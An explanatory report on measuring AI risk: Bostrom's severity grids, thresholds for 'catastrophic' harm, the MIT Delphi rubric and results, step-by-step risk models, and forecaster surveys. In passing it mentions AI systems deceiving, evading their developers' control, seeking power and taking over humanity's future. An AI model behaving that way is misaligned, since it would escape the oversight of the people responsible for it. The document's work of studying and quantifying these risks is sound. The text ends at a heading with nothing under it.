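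*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) enlarged the grid to 15 cells. It added two levels of scope for time. Trans-generational harms affect many generations, and pan-generational harms affect all or almost all future generations. Severity now had three levels: imperceptible, endurable (significant, but without completely ruining quality of life) and crushing (death, or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life). The table gives Bostrom's own example and an AI example for ten of the cells.

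| Scope | Severity | Bostrom's example | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Imperceptible | Loss of one hair | A music app suggests a song the listener dislikes |
| Personal | Endurable | Stolen car | A scammer with a cloned voice cheats someone out of a month's pay |
| Personal | Crushing | Fatal car crash | A patient dies after a chatbot gets a dose wrong |
| Local | Endurable | Recession in one country | Trading programs set off a financial crisis in one country |
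| Local | Crushing | Genocide | A regime uses face recognition to find and kill an ethnic minority |
| Global | Endurable | Thinning of the ozone layer | AI-written malware disrupts banks around the world for a month |
| Global | Crushing | Short-lived global tyranny | A government uses AI surveillance to rule the world for ten years, then falls |
| Trans-generational | Endurable | Dark age | People leave research to AI for two centuries and forget how to do it |
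| Pan-generational | Endurable | Destruction of cultural heritage | Thousands of languages die out for good because AI systems work badly in them |
| Pan-generational | Crushing | Existential risk | AI systems kill everyone, or take control of humanity's future permanently |

In Bostrom's later grid, existential risks are harms that are both crushing and pan-generational. This grid also reclassified some other harms. In 2002 Bostrom classed a Nazi-style global regime lasting ten years as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. In the later grid a short-lived global tyranny is crushing, and only its limited scope keeps it from being existential. Bostrom's view of tyranny had not changed, but the prospect of recovery, which lowered the severity in the first grid, lowers the scope in the second. Readers therefore need to know which grid a label such as "endurable" comes from.

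One event can also belong in several cells, depending on who is harmed, so an assessor has to decide whose loss to grade before choosing a cell. Bostrom noted that the ten-year regime would be terminal for many individuals and for the groups it persecuted. The ransomware attack on a hospital network is endurable for the city but crushing for a patient who dies in a diverted ambulance.

Bostrom put two possible extensions of the grid in brackets. A harm of "cosmic" scope would also prevent intelligent life from arising in the part of the universe that events on Earth could affect, as might happen if a hostile AI spread through space. A harm of "hellish" severity would be much worse than death.

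### Why existential risk has a grade of its own

Bostrom's argument for singling out this corner of the grid starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second prevents all future generations from existing.

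Bostrom estimated that future generations could include about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. Reducing the chance of losing those lives by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, is then worth as much in expectation as saving 100 million lives.

The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whether or not the person already exists. Someone who cares only about people alive today would count about 8 billion lives lost in an extinction, less than a millionth of the calculation's total. For that person, going from 99% dead to 100% dead would add some 80 million deaths to nearly 8 billion, and the corner of the grid has no special status. Bostrom mentions the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity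 dies out, provided it is not too soon.

People also disagree about what belongs in the corner. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life originating on Earth with premature extinction, or with the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Besides extinction, this covers three kinds of failure:

- permanent stagnation, in which humanity never comes close to the greatest technological capability it could achieve;
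- flawed realisation, in which it gets there but in a dismal form that nobody can repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there with good prospects and later ruins them.

A peaceful world that stopped developing for good would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, even if its inhabitants were content. Whether that is a disaster depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is for. CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, a web version of the AI Safety Atlas chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, repeats a definition based on deaths, in which an existential risk is one that could kill everyone, or so many people that the survivors could not rebuild today's living standards. This definition does not require judgements about potential, but it leaves out a permanent world dictatorship that kills few people, which CeSIA gives as an example of an existential risk.

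### Outcomes worse than extinction

Both definitions place extinction in the highest grade, but people who study suffering risks, or s-risks, argue that some outcomes would be worse. S-risks are risks of suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering in human history. Grey and Segerie describe scenarios in which people create trillions of artificial minds that can suffer, and use them for computational labour under terrible conditions or in scientific simulations. They class s-risks as a special kind of existential risk, so the ordinary grid puts these outcomes in the same cell as extinction.

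Sharing a cell matters if people use the grid to set priorities. Bostrom suggested as a rule of thumb that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of avoiding any existential catastrophe. In an invented example, a policy would cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1% but raise the chance of a hellish future from 0.1% to 0.5%. The total risk falls from 2.1% to 1.5%, so the rule favours the policy. But if a hellish future is *k* times as bad as extinction, the expected loss goes from 2 + 0.1*k* to 1 + 0.5*k* (in hundredths of an extinction), and the policy does more harm than good when *k* exceeds 2.5.

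A severity scale should have room for an outcome whether or not it is likely. Doubts that artificial minds will ever suffer, or that anyone would create so many of them, are about likelihood, so they don't answer the challenge to the scale itself. Rejecting that challenge requires believing that no existence is worse than none, which is hard to believe of a life that contains only torture. Bostrom accepted that on some theories of value there are states much worse than death, but he did not explore the "hellish" column.

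### Where "catastrophic" begins

Writers agree even less about what counts as catastrophic, the grade below existential. For the Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the repository's 24 subdomains and counted more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic. They report that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity, used a threshold of 800 million deaths, roughly a tenth of humanity.

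Developers and lawmakers use lower figures for deaths. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, uses the term "severe harm". OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), a law on the most capable, or "frontier", models, sets the lowest threshold.

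| Source | Term | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament | Catastrophe | 800 million deaths | No figure | None |
| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic risk | About 10% of the world's population affected | No figure | Geographically widespread, with recovery possible |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Either is enough, as is a comparable harm of another kind, such as global democratic collapse |
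| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Either is enough |
| State of California | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Either is enough, but it must come from a single incident of a listed kind |

The top two rows differ greatly, though they look alike. A worldwide internet failure would affect far more than a tenth of humanity but might kill very few people. Grey and Segerie give the 1918 influenza pandemic as an example of a catastrophe. It killed 50 to 100 million people, about 3% to 5% of the world's population at the time, so it qualifies only if "affected" includes people who fell ill and recovered. CeSIA's version of the chapter instead requires a threat to the *survival* of at least 10% of humanity.

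The lowest threshold for people is 50 and the highest is 800 million, so two published probabilities of an AI "catastrophe" may refer to events that have almost nothing in common. Some of these probabilities can still be ranked. Any event that kills 800 million people also passes the Delphi study's threshold, so for the same cause and period, the tournament's kind of catastrophe cannot be more probable than the Delphi study's. Saeri and colleagues cite their more lenient threshold as one reason their results are hard to compare with those of forecasting tournaments.

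The Californian definition has a low threshold but covers few kinds of event. It applies only when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A gang that directs an AI assistant through every step of a ransomware attack is overseeing it, so the attack would probably fall outside the definition even if 60 patients died. Mass unemployment would also fall outside it, whatever the scale, because no single incident causes it.

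The thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes. OpenAI wrote that it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller risks. The company now uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and says that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

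### Five-level rubrics

A threshold separates only two groups of harms. To grade everything in between, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their partners adapted a framework for classifying AI harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Delphi version has five levels, with a description of each level for ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The full rubric, published by MIT FutureTech, the group that hosts the study's results, includes these entries:

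| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
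| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover | Data on more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

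If a hazard could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied. Suppose the attack on the hospital network kills two patients and costs $5 million. Both harms are Substantial. If the gang also copies the records of 1.2 million patients, the privacy breach alone makes the attack Severe, the same grade as an attack that kills half a million people.

The rubric combines scope with severity, because most levels depend on total harm. A loss of $100 million gets the same grade whether 10 million people lose $10 each or 100 families lose $1 million each, although in Bostrom's terms the first might be barely perceptible to anyone. The levels are also wide. Severe covers 100 to a million deaths, and Catastrophic has no upper limit. A disaster that kills 2 million people and the extinction of humanity both score 5, so the rubric loses the distinction that Parfit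 and Bostrom insisted on.

The money column also has a gap. Severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion. Testing the scale on six experts, who explained their reasoning aloud as they used it, showed that some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Work on global catastrophic risks also tends to start at $100 billion or more. Saeri and colleagues therefore raised the start of the catastrophic level to $100 billion, but left the end of the severe level at $10 billion.

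Two experts who both expected a $50 billion loss could therefore have graded it differently. The researchers acknowledge this gap and warn that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks above or below their reference point, a 10% probability of catastrophe.

The AI Incident Tracker, a related MIT project, grades harms that have already occurred. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker began with the same ten areas of harm and added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each of the 13 categories has five levels. A language model reads the reports on each case in the public AI Incident Database and assigns the case a level in every category. The tracker keeps these levels separate, so a deepfake scandal can be graded as severe for psychological harm even if its financial harm is negligible.

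MIT states that the classifier agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. This comparison is hard to interpret until the article with the details is published. If two experts often disagree about whether a harm is Minor or Substantial, a classifier can match their level of agreement and still be unreliable. The team also does spot checks and uses the mistakes it finds to improve the classifier. The classifier can only grade what the reports contain, and people submit those reports voluntarily. "Negligible" also includes cases with no reported harm of that type, so a large number of negligible ratings is not evidence of many small harms.

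### Deaths, money and rights on one scale

A rubric that places different harms at the same level implies that they are roughly equal. The Delphi rubric puts an authoritarian takeover level with the loss of $100 million, and widespread misinformation campaigns level with the loss of $10,000. Few people would accept either comparison if asked directly. Saeri and colleagues give another example, that permanent authoritarian rule may belong closer to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million at which the top level starts.

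The thresholds for deaths and financial loss do not match consistently either. Physical harm becomes Substantial at one death, Severe at 100 and Catastrophic at 1 million. Financial loss reaches the same levels at $1 million, $100 million and $100 billion. One death therefore corresponds to $1 million at the first two thresholds and $100,000 at the third. With the original limit of $10 billion, the third figure would have been $10,000, so the change that created the gap also made the rubric more consistent. The same division gives $20 million per casualty for the Californian law and roughly $100 million for the *Preparedness Framework*. These figures may not have been intended as prices for a life, but a company that took one of these scales literally would make different choices from a company that used another.

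Saeri and colleagues agree that such comparisons involve many difficult judgements, but say they could not have collected severity estimates across such different harms without a rubric. Anyone who sets priorities has to make similar comparisons. If a developer assigns its only safety team to biological weapons instead of privacy, it has decided which matters more, even if it has no written scale. A written scale at least lets other people see the judgement and object to it.

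This is a good argument for having a scale, but it doesn't show that every hazard needs a single grade. An assessor can grade each area of harm separately, as the tracker does. If one hazard is worse than another in every area, the two can be ranked without deciding how many deaths are as bad as a stolen election. That kind of judgment is needed only when each hazard is worse in some area, and then the people deciding can debate just the comparison in front of them. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on the levels. This would make the scale less arbitrary, though AI experts have no special authority on how to weigh harm to elections against other harms.

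The repository's subdomains include the welfare and rights of AI systems, but none of the rubric's ten areas covers harm to AI systems, however many are harmed. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to use the area for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about how to do this, so the researchers left AI welfare out of the main charts and warned against reading its low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. The rubric does not directly cover animals either.

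### Reversibility and speed

Two harms of the same size can differ in whether anyone can undo them. A bank can refund stolen money, for example, but a hospital cannot bring back a patient who has died. Bostrom's grid accounts for reversibility through the word "permanent" and its levels for future generations. Most of the Delphi rubric's levels depend only on size, although its top level for democracy mentions authoritarian "lock-in". Any measure of severity should include reversibility, because a loss is larger if it lasts longer. But reversibility is hard to grade, since people living under a new global tyranny could not know whether it would last.

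Harms also differ in how quickly they develop. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways in which AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken economic and political institutions, until a shock that a more resilient society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Grey and Segerie use the same terms to divide systemic risks. Their accumulative risks include mass unemployment, the concentration of power, and people's growing inability to tell what is true.

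Bostrom's first paper already drew a similar contrast between a "bang", or sudden extinction, and a "whimper", in which an advanced civilisation gradually but irrevocably loses the things we value. The process Kasirzadeh describes is also slow and permanent, but unlike a whimper, it needs a final shock.

Since decisive and accumulative risks can lead to the same catastrophe, speed seems to affect its likelihood more than its severity. A slow decline gives people time to change course, but each step may look too small to justify an expensive response, and there may be no clear moment when the damage becomes permanent. For smaller harms, speed does change the severity. If AI replaces a country's translators over 30 years, most can retire or retrain, but if it replaces them in a year, many will lose their income.

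The *Preparedness Framework* combines speed and reversibility in a single test. OpenAI gives a capability its closest tracking only if, among other conditions, the resulting harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm meets this condition only if it cannot feasibly be repaired. The condition is hard to apply to an accumulative risk, which people could reverse at every stage except the last.

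### Harms without an incident

Accumulative harms are also the ones incident-based scales are most likely to miss. MIT says its tracker does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. If AI lowered the pay of 50 million workers by $2,000 each, every one of those losses would be Negligible on the Delphi rubric, but together they would come to $100 billion, the threshold for the catastrophic level.

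Most of these losses would never be entered in a database, so adding up its entries would miss them. A worker whose pay rises more slowly because of AI may not notice, and could not prove that AI was the cause. To find such a harm, researchers need wage statistics or repeated surveys, and an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

The Delphi study asked experts how much harm each risk would cause over five years and did not limit the answer to one event. An expert could reasonably have counted fraud that costs $25 billion a year as catastrophic, because losses would total $125 billion over the period. Under California's definition, the same fraud would count only if a single incident caused more than $1 billion of the losses and met the law's other conditions.

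## How likely are the harms, and where do the probabilities come from?

Estimates of likelihood come from counts of past incidents, models that break a scenario into steps, and expert elicitation, which is a structured way of collecting probability judgements from specialists. Counts are useful for common harms such as fraud, but there are no past catastrophes to count. Almost every published probability of catastrophe therefore depends on someone's judgement, either directly or through the numbers that go into a model.

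### Counting past incidents

The simplest estimate is a base rate, or how often something has happened in comparable cases. Common harms provide many cases to count. For example, the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure of $10.3 billion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A forecast of next year's losses can start from this trend.

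However, the FBI's total includes crimes that didn't involve AI, and AI's share is hard to work out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. Sources can also differ widely on how much damage an attack did. AI's effect will probably become harder to isolate, because once attackers use AI routinely, there will be few attacks without it for comparison. Researchers may then have to run experiments with recruited participants instead.

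There have been no AI catastrophes so far, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe had been the same in each of the four years since chatbots came into wide use. Even if that chance were 53% a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of four years without a catastrophe. The record therefore rules out only very high probabilities, and the assumption of a constant chance is a poor fit for a technology that changes this fast.

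### Breaking a scenario into steps

Even if an event has never happened, there may be evidence about its parts. The Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of nuclear accidents from the failures that would have to precede them. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar method for AI, developed by SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris. The modellers sort possible attacks by attacker, target and method, and pick a few representative scenarios. For each scenario, they estimate how often someone tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much harm a success would do. They use historical data to set a baseline without AI. Experts then look at an AI system's scores on tests of hacking skill and judge how much its help would change each estimate.

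Here is a small example with invented figures, about ransomware attacks on one country's hospitals.

| | Without AI | With an AI assistant | With an AI assistant and safer backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Gang gets into the network | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Gang spreads through it unnoticed | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Gang locks both files and backups | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Successful attacks a year | 8 | 21.6 | 10.8 |
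| Damage a year, at $5 million each | $40 million | $108 million | $54 million |

No single number rises by more than half when the gangs start using AI, but the damage is 2.7 times as high because the increases multiply. In this example, defenders could also halve the damage with safer backups, even though AI has no effect on that step.

Nobody knows such figures exactly, so SaferAI gives each one a range of possible values. It then uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of combinations from these ranges, to show how uncertain the total is. In SaferAI's models of AI-assisted hacking, AI increased the risk across different types of attack. It gave attackers new abilities in some, while in others it let them work faster or allowed less skilled people to take part.

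The simulation can still give a wrong answer if the modellers treat the steps as independent, as most current models do. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the AI is equally likely to be weak (a 10% chance of success at each step) or strong (50% at each). The average chance of success at each step is 30%, so treating the steps as independent gives 9% for the whole attack. But the AI is either weak at both steps or strong at both, so the attack has a 1% chance of success if the AI is weak and 25% if it is strong, which averages to 13%. A modeller could include these connections, but a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs to consider.

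A model also leaves out scenarios nobody thought of, so workshop participants regarded many current estimates as lower bounds. A lower bound is good enough for choosing between two defences, but it cannot show that a system is safe. Unlike flood modellers, modellers of AI catastrophes have no records to check their work against.

When there isn't enough data, the probabilities have to come from experts, or from language models told to answer as experts would. Jackson and colleagues call recent work with language models promising because the models' estimates correlate with people's. But the correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and using AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI is somewhat circular.

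The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the step-by-step method for a much more speculative scenario, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. Hadshar, who summarised several estimates of AI risk together with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists Carlsmith's probabilities for events by 2070, each assuming the ones before it:

- people can build AI systems capable of this, at a feasible cost: 65%;
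- they have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%;
- it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power than ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40%;
- some of the systems do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.

Multiplying these gives about 14%. Lowering each figure by 10 percentage points would give 6%, and raising each by 10 points would give 25%. Every figure is Carlsmith's own judgement, so the model's result is expert opinion. Splitting the estimate into steps is still useful, because a critic who thinks 14% is far too high can say which step is wrong.

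### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues asked experts about all 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, nearly all with at least two years of relevant work experience, and surveyed them in three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw how the others had answered, read their anonymous reasons and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

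For each risk, the experts estimated how severe the harm would be by September 2030 by dividing 100 percentage points among the rubric's five levels of severity, up to catastrophic (over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm). They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which organisations and governments take no additional precautions against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers deliberately kept these descriptions short, so different experts may have imagined different policies. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 (environmental harm) to 163 (lack of transparency).

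Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, only five risks remained above 10%, but all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The table gives the results for the five risks that the experts expected to cause the most severe harm.

| Risk | Probability of catastrophe under business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
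|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

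The confidence intervals show how much the averages might change with another sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. Because the intervals overlap so much, the order of the risks is uncertain, and the average for false information could well have been below 10% with another sample.

The percentages are also means, so a few very high estimates can raise them a lot. If eight experts out of ten said 5% and the other two said 85%, the mean would be 21%, close to the figures in the top two rows, although most of the group thought a catastrophe unlikely. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts did differ sharply in the probability they gave the catastrophic level. They disagreed more about AI welfare, misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. On misaligned AI,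 some experts thought that current kinds of system could not have goals of their own, while others expected systems that could sustain sophisticated attacks on infrastructure by 2030.

The researchers didn't ask the experts how likely at least one catastrophe was, and this probability cannot be calculated from the experts' answers. Adding the probabilities doesn't work, because 18 risks of at least 10% each would come to at least 180%. If each risk had a probability of exactly 10% and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the risks overlap and affect each other. A biological weapon designed with AI belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and competition between developers causes harm mainly by making other risks worse. In the extreme case, where the other risks lead to catastrophe only when dangerous capabilities do too, the chance of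 at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%, the same as for dangerous capabilities alone.

#### Who answered

People who worry about AI are more likely to choose a career in AI risk and to answer a long survey about it. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited through channels they could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. If, for illustration, those who answered gave an average of 21% and those who did not would have said 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 8%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have inflated the results, and that experts may be especially concerned about their own field.

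Specialists may not always be the most alarmed. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, excessive reliance on AI came 8th, but those who knew that subject placed it 20th for severity. This is only weak evidence, because the two rankings came from different questions.

The experts also judged who would suffer from each risk and who should deal with it. They rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. They agreed on extreme cases much more than on moderate ones. At least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median for 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings, but for only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ratings.

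MIT's study website, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The paper cites American dam safety guidelines for a similar claim. But its footnotes describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies, and the 10% as just a reference level for comparing risks. Peter Slattery, a co-author, made the more modest claim to Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that experts think these risks deserve attention now. The study supports that claim much better than it supports treating the percentages as measured probabilities, like a dam's chance of failing.

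### Specialists against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether specialists and good general forecasters would agree if they had time and incentives to persuade each other. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. They made individual forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers.

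The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for distant questions, which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts. The table shows the median forecasts for AI that Hadshar reports.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
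| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The specialists' probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because their long-range forecasts were unlikely to embarrass them.

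Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how soon advanced AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the participants assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' median rose by a larger factor, but the specialists' was still six times as high, so the two groups must also disagree about how dangerous such AI would be.

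Neither group has shown that its long-range forecasts deserve more trust than the other's. Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower risks, but the top fifth included only five AI specialists. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. Among the specialists, 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

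By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were almost equally accurate on these, although both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Forecasters who did well on the resolved questions were about as worried about long-term risks as those who did badly. Because the superforecasters gave higher risk estimates when they assumed advanced AI, the faster progress is some reason for them to raise their estimates, but it doesn't show whether they were right about what such AI would do.

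In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics worked together in the spring of 2023 to find out why they disagreed. They were still far apart afterwards. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

### Surveys and newer forecasts

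The most quoted figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One version of the question asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A version limited to 100 years produced a mean of 14.4%, which Grey and Segerie cite as the risk of extinction alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task.

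*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be missing arguments that would change their minds, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about AI safety. A survey done at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of respondents can greatly affect the estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question as the 2023 survey to people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard on AI risk. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The slight difference in wording and advances in AI between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

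Estimates depend even on the format of the question. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage, the estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Experts probably have firmer views, but the organisers did not run the same test on them. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, because the report had presented answers to one question as ordinary probabilities when the question had asked panellists to predict other panellists' views.

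Some surveys ask people to rank risks instead of estimating their probabilities. Li's *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey* reports that 350 risk managers in insurance and finance ranked AI first among 17 emerging risks in January 2026. The ranking shows what these managers worry about, but a risk can rank first and still be improbable.

The panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, is the newest large set of forecasts. The median expert gave a 62% probability that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters are therefore not sceptical about every kind of AI harm, and their disagreement with specialists in 2022 was over much larger disasters.

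Experts in the survey also estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, depending on how fast AI improves by 2030. The median estimate was 2% if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

### Matching the threshold and the deadline

The Delphi study's 21.5% is about 60 times the tournament specialists' 0.35% for 2030, but the two figures refer to different events. The table sorts the main results by event and deadline.

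| Event caused by AI | Deadline | Who answered | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | 2030 | Delphi experts, 2025 (mean) | 21.5% |
| One event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | Panel experts, 2026 | About 16% |
| More than 10% of humanity killed within five years | 2030 | Tournament specialists, 2022 | 0.35% |
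| | | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% |
| | | Panel experts, 2026 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| The same | 2100 | Tournament specialists, 2022 | 12% |
| | | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% |
| | | Panel experts, 2026 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |

The expert groups' estimates are much closer when they cover the same event and deadline. The tournament specialists' estimate of 0.35% by 2030 falls between the panel experts' two figures, and their estimate of 12% by 2100 is only slightly above the panel's figure for rapid progress.

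The top two rows are harder to reconcile. The 16% comes from multiplying the panel experts' 62% for 2050 by the one-in-four chance they gave that such an event, if it happens, happens by 2031. The panel's threshold for deaths is lower and its threshold for money is the same, so for single events measured in deaths or money, the Delphi experts' probability should be no higher than the panel's. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5% for just one of their 24 risks. They could also count damage that built up over five years and harms such as the collapse of democracy, which may explain part of the difference. The use of means instead of medians may explain more of it, and the Delphi experts may also be more worried. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but estimates of 2% and 20% would also fit that description.

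### Should anyone use these numbers?

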